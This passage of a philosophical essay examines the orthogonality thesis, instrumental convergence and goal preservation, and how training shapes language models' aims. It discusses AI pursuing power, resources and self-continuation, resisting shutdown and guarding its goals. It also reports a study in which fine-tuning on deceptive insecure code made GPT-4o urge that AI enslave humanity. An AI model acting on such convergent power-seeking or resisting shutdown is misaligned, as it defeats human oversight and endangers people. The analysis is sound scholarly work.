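Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider this thought but needn't accept it. It could also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence would help it reject the idea. To decide whether one goal is better than another, it needs a standard, and its only standard is its present goal, by which nothing is more important than winning at Go.

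The comparison with the general supports Häggström more than Müller and Cannon, because someone who gives up a battle to win a war is still reasoning about means. Müller and Cannon need a case in which the general comes to doubt that the war is worth winning. People do have such doubts, and on Williams's broad view of deliberation, imagining an outcome in detail can give someone a new final end.

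A colleague asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't discover a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that its goal would then never have been simply to make paperclips. Fehige similarly said that Richardson's politician had discovered what he already cared about. Häggström's reply works only for an agent whose goal already settles every comparison, and he admits that it is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

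Müller and Cannon are therefore right that a very intelligent machine might reflect on its ends and change them. But they give no reason to expect it to change them for the better, and two people who reflect equally hard can come to have ends that differ more than before.

### Discovering what is right

Perhaps a machine that was very good at finding things out would find out what is morally right, and would then do it. Häggström points out that this requires three assumptions:

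- There are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's goals.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but doesn't rule it out. Müller and Cannon question whether an agent could have moral insight without any motivation to act on it. But a Go program might learn that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, or cause terrible suffering, and still pursue only Go. Foot's amoral man was in a similar position when he agreed that he was a villain and asked why that should bother him.

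A machine could have *reasons* to be moral without being moral. If there are external reasons, an agent may have one that it could never reach by deliberating from its present motives. Even if Korsgaard were right that anyone who wills an end is committed to certain required ends, a machine could fall short of its commitments, as people do.

The fact that a superintelligent machine would have to master mathematics doesn't by itself show that it would master morality, even if both seem to consist of truths that don't depend on anyone's goals. A machine needs mathematics to achieve almost anything, but it may never need to know whether people's moral beliefs are correct. It can predict and persuade people by knowing what they *believe* about right and wrong. Even if it did find out whether those beliefs are correct, we would still need the third assumption.

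Other possibilities lie between the orthogonality thesis and the Moral Realism Tall Order. Häggström credits Armstrong with suggesting that many different starting goals might lead to a fairly small number of stable ones as agents reflect. If so, we could infer something about an agent's ends from its high intelligence, though not necessarily anything reassuring.

### Means that serve almost any end

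An agent's intelligence may help us predict its instrumental goals, even if it doesn't reveal its final ones. Our robot needs a charged battery whichever cell it is heading for. Bostrom argues more generally that some things, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.

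Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes this idea more precise. Since we don't know what the agent wants, we choose its utility function at random, in a way that favours no outcome over another and rules none out. Roughly, something is a convergent instrumental goal if most of the utility functions we might choose make it rational to pursue.

Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. Behind the first it can choose between outcomes A and B, and behind the second it can only have C. If each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, the first door is the better choice two times out of three. Having more options is a simple kind of power, so we can expect most agents to prefer the first door. But when we see an agent go through it, all we learn about its final goals is that C isn't its favourite.

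Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal has some truth in it, but may not help much with prediction. Without knowing something about an agent's final goals, we can't always say which of its options gives it more power. A similar problem arises if our agent has to choose between C for certain and a coin toss between A and B. If agents typically like just one of the three outcomes and are indifferent between the others, two thirds will prefer the coin toss, but if they typically dislike just one, two thirds will prefer C. Tarsney thinks convergence is more useful for predicting agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power.

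Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, disputes an earlier step. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent agent would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources. This assumes that acquiring them would *promote* almost any goal the agent had. Sharadin argues that neither of the main accounts of promotion, which explain it in terms of the goal's probability or how well the world fits the goal, supports this assumption.

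If Sharadin and Dellsén are right that promotion is always relative to an alternative, we have to ask what the agent would otherwise do. Compared with doing nothing, seizing a country's electricity supply might promote the end of counting sand, but not compared with getting on with the counting. This is a good reason to distrust the general claim. But an agent that compares all its options might still find that seizing the electricity is the best one. The contrastive account doesn't rule this out and only means that we need to know more about the situation.

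According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), when an agent has more than one goal, something can serve one of them without serving the whole set. A robot that wants to fetch coffee has some reason to stay switched on. But if it cares more about obeying an order to shut down, obeying will serve its goals better overall.

These disputes all concern means. An agent that wants to cure a disease and an agent that wants to spread it may both need a laboratory, so even if we could predict perfectly that an agent will try to get one, we still wouldn't know its final end.

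### Whether a rational agent keeps its goals

For almost any final goal, keeping that goal also seems to be a means of achieving it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the usual argument. A machine that makes paperclips and considers making thumbtacks instead needs a criterion for comparing the two goals. If it compares them by how many paperclips would result, it will normally keep its current goal.

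An agent's current goal can sometimes give it reason to adopt a different one. Häggström imagines that a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximiser and tells it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip in sight if it refuses, but will build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser agrees because this is the best way to get more paperclips.

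In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that means-end rationality never requires an agent to keep its goal. Their reason is that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning it isn't a failure to take a required means to a goal the agent has. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and claims only that giving it up isn't instrumentally irrational.

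On the wide-scope reading of the means-end requirement, a student who intends to pass a test but doesn't intend to study can comply by giving up her intention to pass.

A critic in the same discussion replies with the case of Marian, who has the goal of painting a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will stop wanting to paint it before the second. She knows this and doesn't press the button. She does nothing wrong by leaving the wall unfinished on the second day, since she no longer wants to paint it. But according to the critic, she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still had the goal then and knowingly neglected a necessary means to it. Southan, Ward and Semler had anticipated an objection like this, and they answer that means-rationality doesn't forbid setting oneself up to fail at a goal one will no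 longer have when the failure occurs.

The critic seems to be right about Marian. Someone can violate the means-end requirement without having failed at anything yet. On the first day, Marian intends to finish painting the wall and believes she won't unless she now intends to press the button, but she doesn't intend to press it. The requirement forbids this combination. She would comply if she immediately gave up the goal of painting the wall. So means-end rationality allows an agent to drop a goal, but not to keep it without forming the intentions she believes it now requires.

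Requirements aside, what an artificial agent *does* about its goals depends on how it evaluates the future. Some people in the discussion illustrated this with simple models. Suppose a machine makes 10 paperclips today whatever happens. Tomorrow it will make 10 more if it keeps its goal, or 100 cakes if it switches to baking.

| What the machine counts | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it switches |
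|---|---|---|
| Paperclips made today | 10 | 10 |
| Paperclips made on both days | 20 | 10 |
| Whatever it wants on each day | 20 | 110 |

A machine that counts only today's paperclips has no reason to keep its goal. One that counts today's and tomorrow's paperclips will keep it, and one that scores each day by that day's goal will switch to whatever goal is easiest to achieve. Southan replies that the argument isn't about any particular design and doesn't predict what agents will do. That is fair, but it limits what we can learn from the argument about real machines. If engineers build long-range planners that judge the whole future by their present goals, these planners will tend to protect those goals whether or not rationality requires it. They will do so whatever the goals are, so we can't infer their ends from this tendency.

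### How skills and ends develop together

Our robot got its goal from one input and its skill from the rest of the program. Most agents aren't like that. Evolution and upbringing gave people their abilities and their concerns together, and training shapes both in a language model, a program that learns to produce text from enormous amounts of it. So abilities and ends might be correlated in practice even if they could vary independently in principle.

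Learning can also disturb an end directly. A machine whose only goal was to collect phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released, would have to reinterpret its goal or give it up once it learned from modern chemistry that phlogiston doesn't exist. But it couldn't learn from chemistry what to want instead.

Competition might favour some ends over others. A machine that valued knowledge and power for their own sake might outdo one that valued only paperclips and had to keep working out how knowledge and power would lead to more of them. But the paperclip maximiser could pursue knowledge and power as means, and if it did so nearly as well, competition would give the other machine little advantage.

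In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. They learn from text that people wrote, so they absorb human values along with human knowledge. Heylighen thinks they need these values, because an intelligent system without some sense of what is relevant would have too many possibilities to consider.

Language models will therefore probably know a great deal about what people care about, but it is less clear that they will care about the same things. People have written cruel texts as well as kind ones, and a model that predicts both has to represent the values of cruel writers too. Heylighen also says that language models have no goals of their own and adopt the goals in their users' prompts. If so, a user can replace one goal with another without changing the model's abilities, which is very much like changing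 the goal cell.

Many people nevertheless expect more intelligent machines to be more moral. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, asked 353 people about a human or an AI with either high or low instrumental rationality. Participants expected the more instrumentally rational agent to be better at moral judgment and more motivated to act morally. In a follow-up with 362 people, the agent's instrumental rationality increased partway through, and this raised expectations of its moral motivation more when the agent was an AI than when it was a human.

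These experiments don't show whether people's inferences are right. Myers and Everett note growing evidence that more capable AI systems tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and say that capable models without such training don't show the same agreement. If that is correct, a model's abilities are evidence about its ends only as long as developers keep training for both.

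### What language models prefer

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have coherent preferences. They described 500 possible outcomes, had models choose repeatedly between pairs of them, and fitted utilities to the choices. The more capable the model, the better a single set of utilities fitted its choices. The largest models had cyclical preferences (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) less than 1% of the time.

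This is evidence that coherence increases with ability. As with the benefactor and the tormentor, coherence alone doesn't show which ends a model has. But the researchers also found that more capable models had more similar preferences, so in practice a model's ability was some evidence of what it preferred. They suggested that this may be because the models learn from overlapping data, in which case training, rather than intelligence, would explain the resemblance. These preferences may also not be ends, since a model that has to choose between two outcomes will produce an answer even if nothing in it would lead it to pursue either.

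Jan Betley and colleagues changed a model's apparent aims by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of eight, about 20% of its answers were malicious or hostile to people, and some recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers. In the version published in *Nature* in 2026, the rate was as high as 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer and more capable model.

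The same kind of training did not have this effect when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. So the flawed code alone wasn't responsible. The effect seems to have depended on the assistant deceiving people in the examples.

A few thousand coding exercises probably did not make GPT-4o much better or worse at general reasoning, yet they changed what it seemed to favour. That fits the orthogonality thesis, at least if a model's answers are a guide to its aims. But the model differs from the robot in the nine cells, whose goal a programmer could change without changing anything else. When these researchers set out to change how the model writes code, they also changed what it said should happen to humanity.
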